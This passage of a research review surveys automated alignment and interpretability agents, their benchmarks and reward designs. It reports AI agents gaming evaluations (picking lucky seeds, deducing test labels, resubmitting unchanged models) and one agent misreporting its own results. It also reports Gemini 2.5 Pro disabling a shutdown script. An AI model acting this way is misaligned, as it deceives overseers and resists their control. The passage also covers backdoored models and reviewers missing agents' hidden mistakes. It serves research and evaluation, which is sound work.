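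Tests on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the guesses the strong model makes before training, which are much weaker for code. They allowed themselves to retune settings for the new datasets but not to change the methods.

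On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method tested there seems not to have been the 0.97 winner, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective one. Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78 and say that it estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct. It uses the strong model's initial preference between two replies to correct the teacher's mistakes, and on production data those preferences were too slight to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way. A single failed test of one method is weak evidence that nothing from the search would have worked.

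The agents also raised their scores without making progress on the problem. Some found patterns in the data that predicted the answers without the teacher. Others kept whichever random seed scored best, worked out test labels from the scorer's feedback, or ran the code they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

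Testing on different data didn't always expose the tricks. Wen and colleagues held out questions from outside the training distribution, such as harder coding problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data worked on those too. They concluded that people should check an agent's ideas on entirely separate datasets.

The study also shows that the number of candidates can be misleading, because near-copies of an idea give a search few extra chances of finding a good one. When all nine agents started without directions, they quickly converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline. When each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, they kept exploring and scored higher.

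### Ten alignment failures and tests the agents never saw

Wen and colleagues had recommended searching on several datasets and testing on new ones. An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did both. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. A separate model checked each proposed method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and the method then got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card.

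Chen and colleagues scored each behaviour on three to five benchmarks. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by exploiting a quirk of a single benchmark.

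The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The gains also held up in tests outside the search:

- On a withheld benchmark that no agent saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.
- In Petri's simulated conversations, the chosen method did better than the untrained model on almost every behaviour and conversation length.
- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, retraining with the chosen method preserved the gain on the withheld benchmark.

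These are good results, but the tests differ in strength. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld benchmark was another part of one the agents had trained against. Chen and colleagues also used the withheld scores to choose which leading method to use in the Petri and larger-model tests. They describe Petri as the real test because they did not use it to select anything. All three tests compare the methods with an untrained model, so the results show that the methods transfer, but not that methods ranked higher in the search also work better elsewhere.

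For two behaviours, they checked the ranking directly. They took methods from different points on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each. The audits score behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
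| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Above the middle, the deception score was flat within its error bars and the prompt-injection score improved by 0.4. This fits the calculation above, in which the correlation is weaker among candidates with similar scores. The evidence is thin, with four methods for each of two behaviours, and Chen and colleagues present the pattern as an open question. If it is real, most of the hours spent getting from a good method to the best one produced little safety improvement that the audit could detect.

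### Why some gains transferred and others did not

The number of benchmarks in the score probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues tested its effect separately. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. They then gave three more teams one jailbreak benchmark each. Every team did well on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero. In these tests, a higher score on one benchmark predicted almost nothing about scores on the others, even though all were meant to measure the same weakness.

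But one benchmark is sometimes enough. Wen and colleagues' agents searched for methods on one chat dataset, and their best method still worked well on maths. Chen and colleagues say that how well a result generalises depends on which benchmark the agents optimise for, and that this is hard to predict.

The size of the jump also differed:

| | Pando search | Weak-to-strong study | Ten alignment failures |
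|---|---|---|---|
| What agents optimised | One scenario | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per behaviour |
| Nearest transfer test | Other scenarios | Maths and coding data | A withheld benchmark |
| Hardest transfer test | Models with false explanations | Claude Sonnet 4 in production | Petri, and models up to 4.7 times larger |
| Result on the hardest test | Small gain, within error bars | No significant gain | Gain on almost every behaviour |

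The larger models in the August study were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues had picked behaviours and small models with plenty of room for improvement. Moving from a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4 was a much bigger change, and the training system and data were different too. The August methods could also adapt to a new model more easily, because most of them built their training examples from its own answers, while the production attempt in April relied on a signal that wasn't there. Chen and colleagues also tested ten methods on larger models, compared with one on Sonnet 4. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

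Another part of the August study avoided the transfer problem by running the search on the model of interest. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Interpretability researchers can't easily copy this approach, because Petri can score the behaviour of any model, while an answer key for a mechanism exists only for models built to contain it.

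### Checks limit a search, and the search presses on them

A submission can also score higher while getting worse in ways the main score doesn't measure. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues combined ten kinds of safety problem into one score and rejected any submission that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, the best one that passed the checks got 21.6, and every submission between them failed the refusal check. Joint normality fails badly here because, without the check, the search would have chosen a model that looked twice as safe largely because it was less willing to help.

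Checks also have limited precision. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The instruction-following score still fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because the test was too small to detect a fall of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. A search doesn't penalize damage that neither affects the score nor triggers a check, so a team should make its checks at least as precise as the gains it hopes to find.

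Deliberate cheating was less common than in the April study, or at least people caught less of it. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none became a reported result. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the only kind of cheating to reach a leaderboard's top three, and it happened once. Resubmitting exploits the same noise that Claude Code encountered on Pando. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the rate may not stay low with a more determined agent.

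Human reviewers could look for the rest, but they struggle with the volume. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produces a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The metrics the agents optimized often didn't closely match the question the researchers cared about, and it was hard to predict when an agent would cheat.

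*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure leaves agents' mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of coding errors but only 10% of badly chosen counterfactual prompts, and an agent makes 20 mistakes of each kind. If it fixes everything the reviewers notice, two coding errors and 18 bad counterfactuals remain, so the share of mistakes that are hard to see rises from 50% to 90%. If the team then keeps the agents whose work passes review most often, it also favours agents that make hard-to-see mistakes.

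Known answers would let someone measure this effect in interpretability. A team could have agents search for explanations of semi-synthetic transformers, ask reviewers to accept or reject each explanation without seeing the answer key, and calculate the share of accepted explanations that are wrong. If that share rises as the search goes on, the agents are improving faster at passing review than at explaining the models.

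## Can agents be trained on problems with known answers?

A search over agent designs changes the prompts, tools and code around a language model but leaves the model's weights alone. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code try 78 variants on Pando, GPT-5.1's weights did not change. Training changes the weights, so what the model learns could carry over to new tools and subject models.

A team could use known answers to train either an explainer or an interpretability agent. An explainer is a model that takes in part of a subject model, such as its activations, and writes an explanation without running experiments. An agent has to choose experiments, run them and draw a conclusion. Researchers have trained several explainers but have published much less work on training agents.

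### Labels, rewards and a supply of problems

A known answer can serve directly as a training label for an explainer. If $M_i$ is a subject model, $q_i$ a question about it and $y_i$ the right answer, training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid M_i, q_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid M_i, q_i)$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the right answer. The label specifies the exact words the explainer should have written.

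Nobody has a label like this for an agent's experiments, because a known circuit fixes the right conclusion but not the right series of tool calls. A team can instead score each attempt and use reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is one attempt, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ after seeing $s_t$. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit. If an agent makes six tool calls, one of them a pointless ablation, and then names the right role for a component, training makes all six calls more likely. The pointless call loses its credit only over many attempts, as it turns up in failures as often as in successes.

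Reinforcement learning needs many problems, and a generator has to keep producing new ones so that the agent can't memorize the answers. Tracr usually compiles a random program into a transformer in under a second (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*), whereas training 10,000 semi-synthetic transformers would take 10,000 to 80,000 hours on a graphics card. The problems that take the least compute to produce have the least realistic weights.

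### A decompiler for compiled transformers

Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs and compiled them into transformers with Tracr. Their generator builds each program by repeatedly picking a function and filling in its inputs from the variables available so far. It discards programs that crash, take too long to compile or fail Tracr's validator. This produced about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each paired with its compiled transformer.

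They then trained a network to recover the program from the weights. It reads each weight matrix as one long vector, with a note of where the matrix sits and what it does, and writes the program piece by piece. Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 newly generated programs in two modes. In one, the network saw the true program up to the piece it was predicting. In the other, it had to build on its own earlier output:

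| Result on 1,000 test programs | Given the true program so far | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Program identical to the original | about 30% | 26% |
| Program compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Program gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The abstract's two main figures, more than 30% exact and more than 70% equivalent, come from different modes. The right-hand column is the fairer measure of decompiling because, in practice, nobody would have the true program.

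The result probably depends heavily on Tracr. Its compiled weights are sparse and regular, so the network only has to learn to reverse a fixed translation. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that weights from ordinary training are dense and unstructured by comparison. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5% had an exact duplicate and about 60% behaved identically to at least one other program. Matches between test programs and the 533,000 training programs would be more common than that, and Thurnherr and Riesen do not mention removing them.

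Functional equivalence is also a loose standard for interpretability. Some of the network's "errors" are harmless, such as writing the absolute value of a number that can never be negative. But two programs that sort by different methods also count as equivalent, even though only one of them describes how the transformer sorts.

The decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the transformers it could decompile, so it can't be used on a large model. Thurnherr and Riesen suggested trying compressed Tracr models next. Other researchers have since trained language models, which can already write explanations, to interpret activations or weight changes.

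### Explainers that read activations

Activation oracles, which AuditBench included among its tools, are explainers that answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the subject model's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in the question, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

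The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Its training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden instruction given to the subject model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations it was given. These prediction problems need no human labels, so only the amount of available text limits their number.

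Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on tasks unlike any of these. Further training had taught the subject models facts or habits that never appeared in the prompt, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. For 20 models that give hints about a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For models that secretly follow encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best other method on three of four such auditing tasks. Adding more kinds of training data usually helped, and 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test did best with the full mixture.

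The oracles were much less successful at recalling invented biographical facts from a person's name. The open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the full training did no better than narrower versions. Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often guess wrong without expressing doubt, because their training never taught them to.

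In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame some of this on the training questions. Many asked for details that the activations may not contain, which teaches an oracle to guess. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, without learning anything a reader of the text wouldn't know. To discourage both, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The second part provides the known answer.

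Replacing the old questions with these, with no other changes, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.435. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal, and say the bigger improvement is that the oracle is easier to use. When they trained the oracle further on narrow tasks, it consistently failed to beat linear probes, which take far fewer resources to train.

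### Explainers that read weight changes or predict interventions

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created problems with known answers by making 4,760 variants of a language model. Each variant brings up one topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message starts with a particular three-digit code. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these variants name its topic.

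On 100 variants held out from training, the adapter for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, while asking each variant 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. A second adapter, trained on 8,760 variants that had themselves been trained on invented news stories, scored 4.22 at recovering the headline behind the stories.

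But each adapter failed on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking the models directly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training set. Each adapter, trained on thousands of fresh problems from one generator, evidently learned to solve only that generator's problems, and a held-out set from the same generator could not reveal this.

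Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these got none of the 100 held-out cases right on any of five models. The researchers suspect that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger is harder than reporting the behaviour. An agent has an advantage over an explainer here because there are only 1,000 three-digit codes, and an agent that knew the format could try them all.

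Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used ordinary models with nothing planted in them. They took their labels from existing interpretability methods. One set of labels describes which inputs activate an SAE feature. The table compares explainers for Llama-3.1-8B that learned from these labels with a baseline that copies the label of the most similar training feature. The last two columns measure how well a description predicts the real activations, on kinds of vector absent from training:

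| Explainer | Unseen SAE features, marked by a judge (0–100) | Whole activations (correlation × 100) | Differences between activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain Llama | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between Llama and Qwen to "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that a model already works in its own representations and any other model must first learn to translate them. Either way, a team would probably need a separate explainer for each family of subject models.

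The feature labels are imperfect. After training, Llama's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels it was trained on (45.1 against 43.3), so rewarding it for matching those labels would sometimes have penalized a better description.

The other labels don't have this problem, because they are the results of experiments. Li and colleagues patched an activation, recorded whether the subject model's answer changed and to what, and trained an explainer to predict the outcome. After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions of its own patching results were an exact match 64.0% of the time, against 54.1% for Llama trained on the same data and 5.0% for Qwen without training. Anyone can generate many such labels from any model they can run. But each label covers only one intervention, and a general account of the mechanism has to cover many.

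### Training compared with looking things up

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained explainers learn anything beyond what a search of their training data would give. Their agent, HARP, involves no training. It stores 26 million activations alongside the text that produced them, looks up the ones most similar to a target and reads their text. It then guesses a concept, subtracts that concept's direction from the target and searches again using what is left.

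HARP beat both an activation oracle and an SAE at listing the main concepts in a passage. It was about as good as the oracle at detecting whether a concept was present (AUC 0.89 against 0.88), and better when the negative examples were closely related to the concept (0.86 against 0.76). Its results on eliciting secrets were mixed, although the abstract claims a win. HARP was better at finding which gender a model assumed its user to be (94% against 91%) but worse at finding secret words (73% against 80%).

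Karvonen and colleagues reported 21% for the oracle they released, tested on 20 secret-word models. Balasubramanian and Feizi got 80% with the same oracle and models, but they gave the oracle activations from a different position and also accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame". Rewards based on these two scoring rules would train an oracle on noticeably different tasks.

Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline, also a form of retrieval, did clearly worse than training. But it could only copy a single label, whereas HARP's language model reads many passages and searches repeatedly. Anyone who trains an explainer should probably compare it with a retrieval agent like HARP's, since the training would be hard to justify if a simple lookup did equally well.

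### Reinforcement learning for investigators

Searches of arXiv found no published case of interpretability agents being trained with reinforcement learning on compiled circuits, semi-synthetic transformers or planted behaviours, though such work may exist under another description. Karvonen and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a future direction for oracles. Goel and colleagues expect harder questions to need it, so that a model could reason at length before answering.

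The closest published work comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains a language model to write prompts that make a target model behave in a specified way, such as producing an exact string or meeting a written description. It reports success rates above 80% on both. The reward is easy to compute because one can run the prompt and check the response.

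This is almost the reverse of AuditBench's task, in which the investigator has to discover the behaviour. Transluce's investigator is given the behaviour and looks for a prompt that produces it. It writes a single prompt and does not examine the target's internals. The paper describes investigators that use tools over many turns as a goal for later work.

Rare behaviours cause a further difficulty. If a target behaves badly in one response out of 100,000, an investigator that samples a few responses per prompt almost always gets a reward of zero, and a prompt that makes the behaviour ten times more common looks no better. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher described a smoother reward called the propensity bound, which samples responses from a separate proposal model. A standard bound of this type is

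$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log r(y) + \log p(y) - \log q(y)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the target's distribution of responses to a prompt, $q$ is the proposal model's, and $r(y)$ is how well response $y$ shows the behaviour. The right-hand side increases as the behaviour becomes more likely, even if the target never produces it in a sample. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes agents that learned this way to write realistic prompts for several open models.

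Circuit problems allow partial credit, since an agent can be right about one component and wrong about another. Scoring components separately would give a less sparse reward than scoring the explanation as a whole.

### Rewarding the label

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out that the most easily audited successes of AI research pair a language model with an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs. Known-answer circuits have such a checker for the label, but a language model usually judges the written explanation. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that people can manipulate such judges, and that small changes, such as reordering the options, can shift scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend checking with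 a program wherever possible.

Rewarding an agent only for the right label would give it little reason to experiment. Guessing from the components' names already gets 64% of AgenticInterpBench's labels right, and testing hypotheses raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on component descriptions by only 0.07. If scores on single components have a standard deviation of about 0.4, it would take roughly 260 attempts with testing and 260 without to detect that gain at two standard errors. Any penalty for long attempts could easily outweigh the gain, and the agent would learn to guess.

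Such a reward also discourages an agent from admitting that it doesn't know. Tu and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a version with heavy reinforcement learning, on factual questions. The number left unanswered fell from 480 to 81, but accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest. (Other kinds of reasoning training had a similar effect, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.) Suppose an agent gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability $p$, answering pays only when

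$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the agent should always guess. With $\lambda = 3$, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and guessing labels from component names would score −0.44 on average. But an agent that starts out right less than 75% of the time could learn to decline everything and never discover that experiments help. It would make sense to start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

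### Rewarding the evidence and the experiments

A checker could also require evidence, for instance by confirming that the code ran and that the reported numbers match its output. This would catch invented results, but an agent could still guess the answer and then run an ablation only to satisfy the checker. Tu and colleagues describe a similar problem with rewarding a model for both a right answer and a valid chain of reasoning, since the chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

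A reward based on prediction is harder to fake. The agent would write its explanation, a second model that sees only the explanation would predict the results of new patching experiments, and the agent's reward would be the share of correct predictions. Running the subject model gives the true results, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste in wording. This method would work on ordinary models too. The method's weakness is that different mechanisms can respond identically to the chosen interventions, so predicting outputs would not teach an agent to tell them apart. In the fraction-of-x model, for example, swapping either of the two components has the same effect.

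The quality of the experiments themselves is the hardest thing to reward. Khan and colleagues' two human raters agreed only moderately on whether an experiment tested its hypothesis, and a judge model trained to imitate them would be a shaky basis for a reward. Models built to order allow a more objective check. A team could run the agent's test on one model where the hypothesis is true and on a twin where it is false, and reward

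$$D = P(\text{test supports } H \mid H \text{ true}) - P(\text{test supports } H \mid H \text{ false})$$

A test that mean-ablates the head in the fraction-of-x model would score close to zero, while one that measures where the head attends could score close to 1. The team would have to specify the hypothesis, because an agent that chose its own would learn to propose claims that are trivial to test. The twins must also differ in something the construction method controls. The training used for InterpBench's models doesn't control attention patterns, so it can't be used to make twins that differ in them.

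After any such training, the trained and untrained interpretability agents should be compared with equal numbers of tool calls and attempts. Tu and colleagues report that the apparent gains from reinforcement learning often shrink when the original model gets as many attempts per question as the trained one. Goel and colleagues' failed swap between topics and headlines suggests also testing on problems from a different generator.

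## How closely do the scores track success on questions about frontier models?

A user asks Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a short animation script. Gemma replies that the call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. Nobody planted this mistake, so there is no answer key for its cause.

An explanation of the mistake can still be tested, for example by checking whether it predicts what the model will do in a new case. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent blamed the function's parameter names, `max` and `min`, because they suggest a range. If that is right, renaming them `a` and `b` should prevent the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original script and in 1 of 30 after the renaming.

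An explanation can also lead to an intervention that works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the task and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always allowed it.

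Or an investigator can report a problem that someone then confirms, for instance by finding the faulty training data that caused it.

These checks show whether one claim held up, but not how much the explanation left out. Renaming the parameters shows that their names affect Gemma's behavior, but not which components read the names.

### The models that benchmarks use

| Benchmark or study | Subject models | Parameters | What each model does in the test |
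|---|---|---|---|
| TracrBench | Compiled from programs | Up to 2.7 million | One programmed task |
| InterpBench, AgenticInterpBench | Small transformers trained to follow programs | Tiny | One programmed task |
| MIB | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.1 to 8 billion | Short prompts with short answers |
| Pando | Gemma-2-2B with a planted rule | 2 billion | One yes-or-no answer |
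| SAEScientist-Bench | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 9 billion | Reads short texts, answers short requests |
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B with a planted behaviour (also a Qwen 3 14B set) | 70 billion | Holds conversations |
| Frontier models of 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others | Not published | Reason at length and act through tools over many steps |

AuditBench's models are about 26,000 times larger than the biggest in TracrBench, but size is only part of the gap between benchmarks and frontier models. Google DeepMind argues that most interpretability techniques work poorly on today's important behaviours, which involve complex environments, tool calls and long chains of thought. Gradients can't pass through the partly random choices a reasoning model makes when it picks each word.

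Gradient-based attribution did best in MIB's circuit track and on Pando, where the model answers immediately after the prompt. If a frontier model writes several thousand words of reasoning before it answers, an investigator has to choose which word to take the gradient from, and neither benchmark tests that choice.

### HyVE on a circuit nobody built

Khan and colleagues tested their agent, HyVE, on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Other researchers had located the circuit but hadn't worked out what each component does. Khan and colleagues determined the components' roles themselves, using interventions on 99 prompts of the form "A+B+C=", all of which Llama answers correctly.

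Their circuit has ten components. Five attention heads carry the three numbers to the end of the prompt. One of them, head 13 in layer 15, puts about 88% of its attention on the second number, and setting its output to zero cuts Llama's accuracy from 100% to 37%. The MLP in layer 20 builds features that later layers use. Khan and colleagues kept the other four components as decoys. For example, removing the MLP in layer 31 lowers accuracy by only one point, although it looks as though it writes the answer because the logit lens ranks the right answer among its five most likely words in 57% of prompts.

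Three people rated HyVE's description of each component, and the majority decided:

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score for component descriptions on AgenticInterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.59 |

Gemini had the best written explanations on the benchmark and by far the worst here. It often took where a head attends, or what the logit lens showed, as proof that the component mattered. AgenticInterpBench can't detect this mistake because it gives the agent only components that belong to the circuit. Almost all of them change the answer when patched, so an agent that assumes every component matters is nearly always right.

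The circuit also has backups, which InterpBench's training method removes from its models. Head 1 in layer 16 carries the third number, but Llama does just as well without it because two stronger heads do the same job. Claude first proposed that head 1 was a main route for the third number, but its own test refuted that. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed the two stronger heads as well. In the human analysis, accuracy was 41% without those two heads and 12% with head 1 removed too. An agent has to repeatedly propose and test explanations to find this, and the benchmark's scores reward that only weakly.

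Claude's lead over Gemini on the ten components is statistically significant (an exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on which components each got right), but its lead over GPT-5.4 is not. However, all ten components come from one circuit, and a single recurring mistake could account for most of Gemini's errors, so Gemini might have ranked near the top again on a circuit without decoys.

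None of the benchmark's scores ranks the three models in the order they finished on Llama, but the number of output tokens they produced on the full benchmark does. Claude produced 2.94 million, GPT-5.4 2.38 million and Gemini 0.69 million. With only three models, an unrelated measure has a one in six chance of matching that order, so this is at most a hint that Gemini did less checking.

### Ten agents look for features in Gemma

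*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of agents on a naturally trained model. It uses Gemma-2-9B-IT and sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained for that model. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese text, cats, tax filings or clinical symptom reports, and one of two layers. The agent has to find the feature, out of 131,072, that best represents the concept.

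The agent writes test texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool that either lists the most active features or measures particular ones. It can do this any number of times before submitting a feature. To find a Portuguese feature, for example, it might compare a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish translation and with an English sentence about Portugal.

The reference for each task is a feature chosen by human experts, so it is a standard to compare with and not a known answer. Three scores use it or sit beside it. The rank score asks how prominent the feature is among all the features when Gemma reads texts about the concept:

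$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the average position of the agent's feature and $r_{\text{exp}}$ that of the expert's, with 1 for the most active. A score of 100 means they are equally prominent, and the maximum is 200. The activation score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from similar texts that aren't:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

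Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and therefore a score of 0. For the steering score, the benchmark adds the feature's direction to Gemma's activations and checks whether its answers change towards the concept:

$$\text{Steering} = 25\,\max(0,\ T_f - T_c)$$

GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. $T_f$ is the average rating when steering with the feature. $T_c$ is the higher of two averages, one without steering and one with a random direction of the same size. The factor of 25 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score is the mean of the three.

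Each agent did every task three times:

| Agent | Overall (± standard deviation across runs) | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 ± 1.9 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 ± 0.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 ± 2.2 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 ± 1.0 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 ± 5.4 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
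| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 ± 0.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 ± 0.9 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 ± 2.8 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 ± 2.6 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 ± 7.4 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

Agents came close to the experts at finding selective features, but the best agent's steering score was only about half theirs (31.5 against 57.8). This gap is weak evidence for Tan and colleagues' conclusion that agents lag in causal validation, because the agents had no way to steer. Their tool returned only activations and ranks, so an agent choosing between two selective features couldn't check which one changed Gemma's answers. Some of the expert features came from public lists of features that people already use for steering. The benchmark doesn't show whether agents with a steering tool would close much of the gap or fail to use the tool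 well.

The transcripts give better evidence about skill. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats (32.9), but it also tried "Copycat killer" (44.0) and "Catalytic converter" (24.5), concluded that the feature detected the letters c-a-t, and rejected it. In one run of the Portuguese task, the same model wrote sensible comparisons but submitted a feature that responded more to an English sentence (4.5) than to a Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that fired at 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called that response negligible in its report. Misreading one's own results seems likely to carry over to real research, and it doesn't depend on the expert's choice of feature.

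### How firm the ranking is

The top three agents are within a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. The order also depends on the mix of tasks. Kimi K3 did best on the eight tasks about professional topics. If the benchmark's four categories counted equally, Opus 5 would lead with about 65.0 and Kimi would have 64.1.

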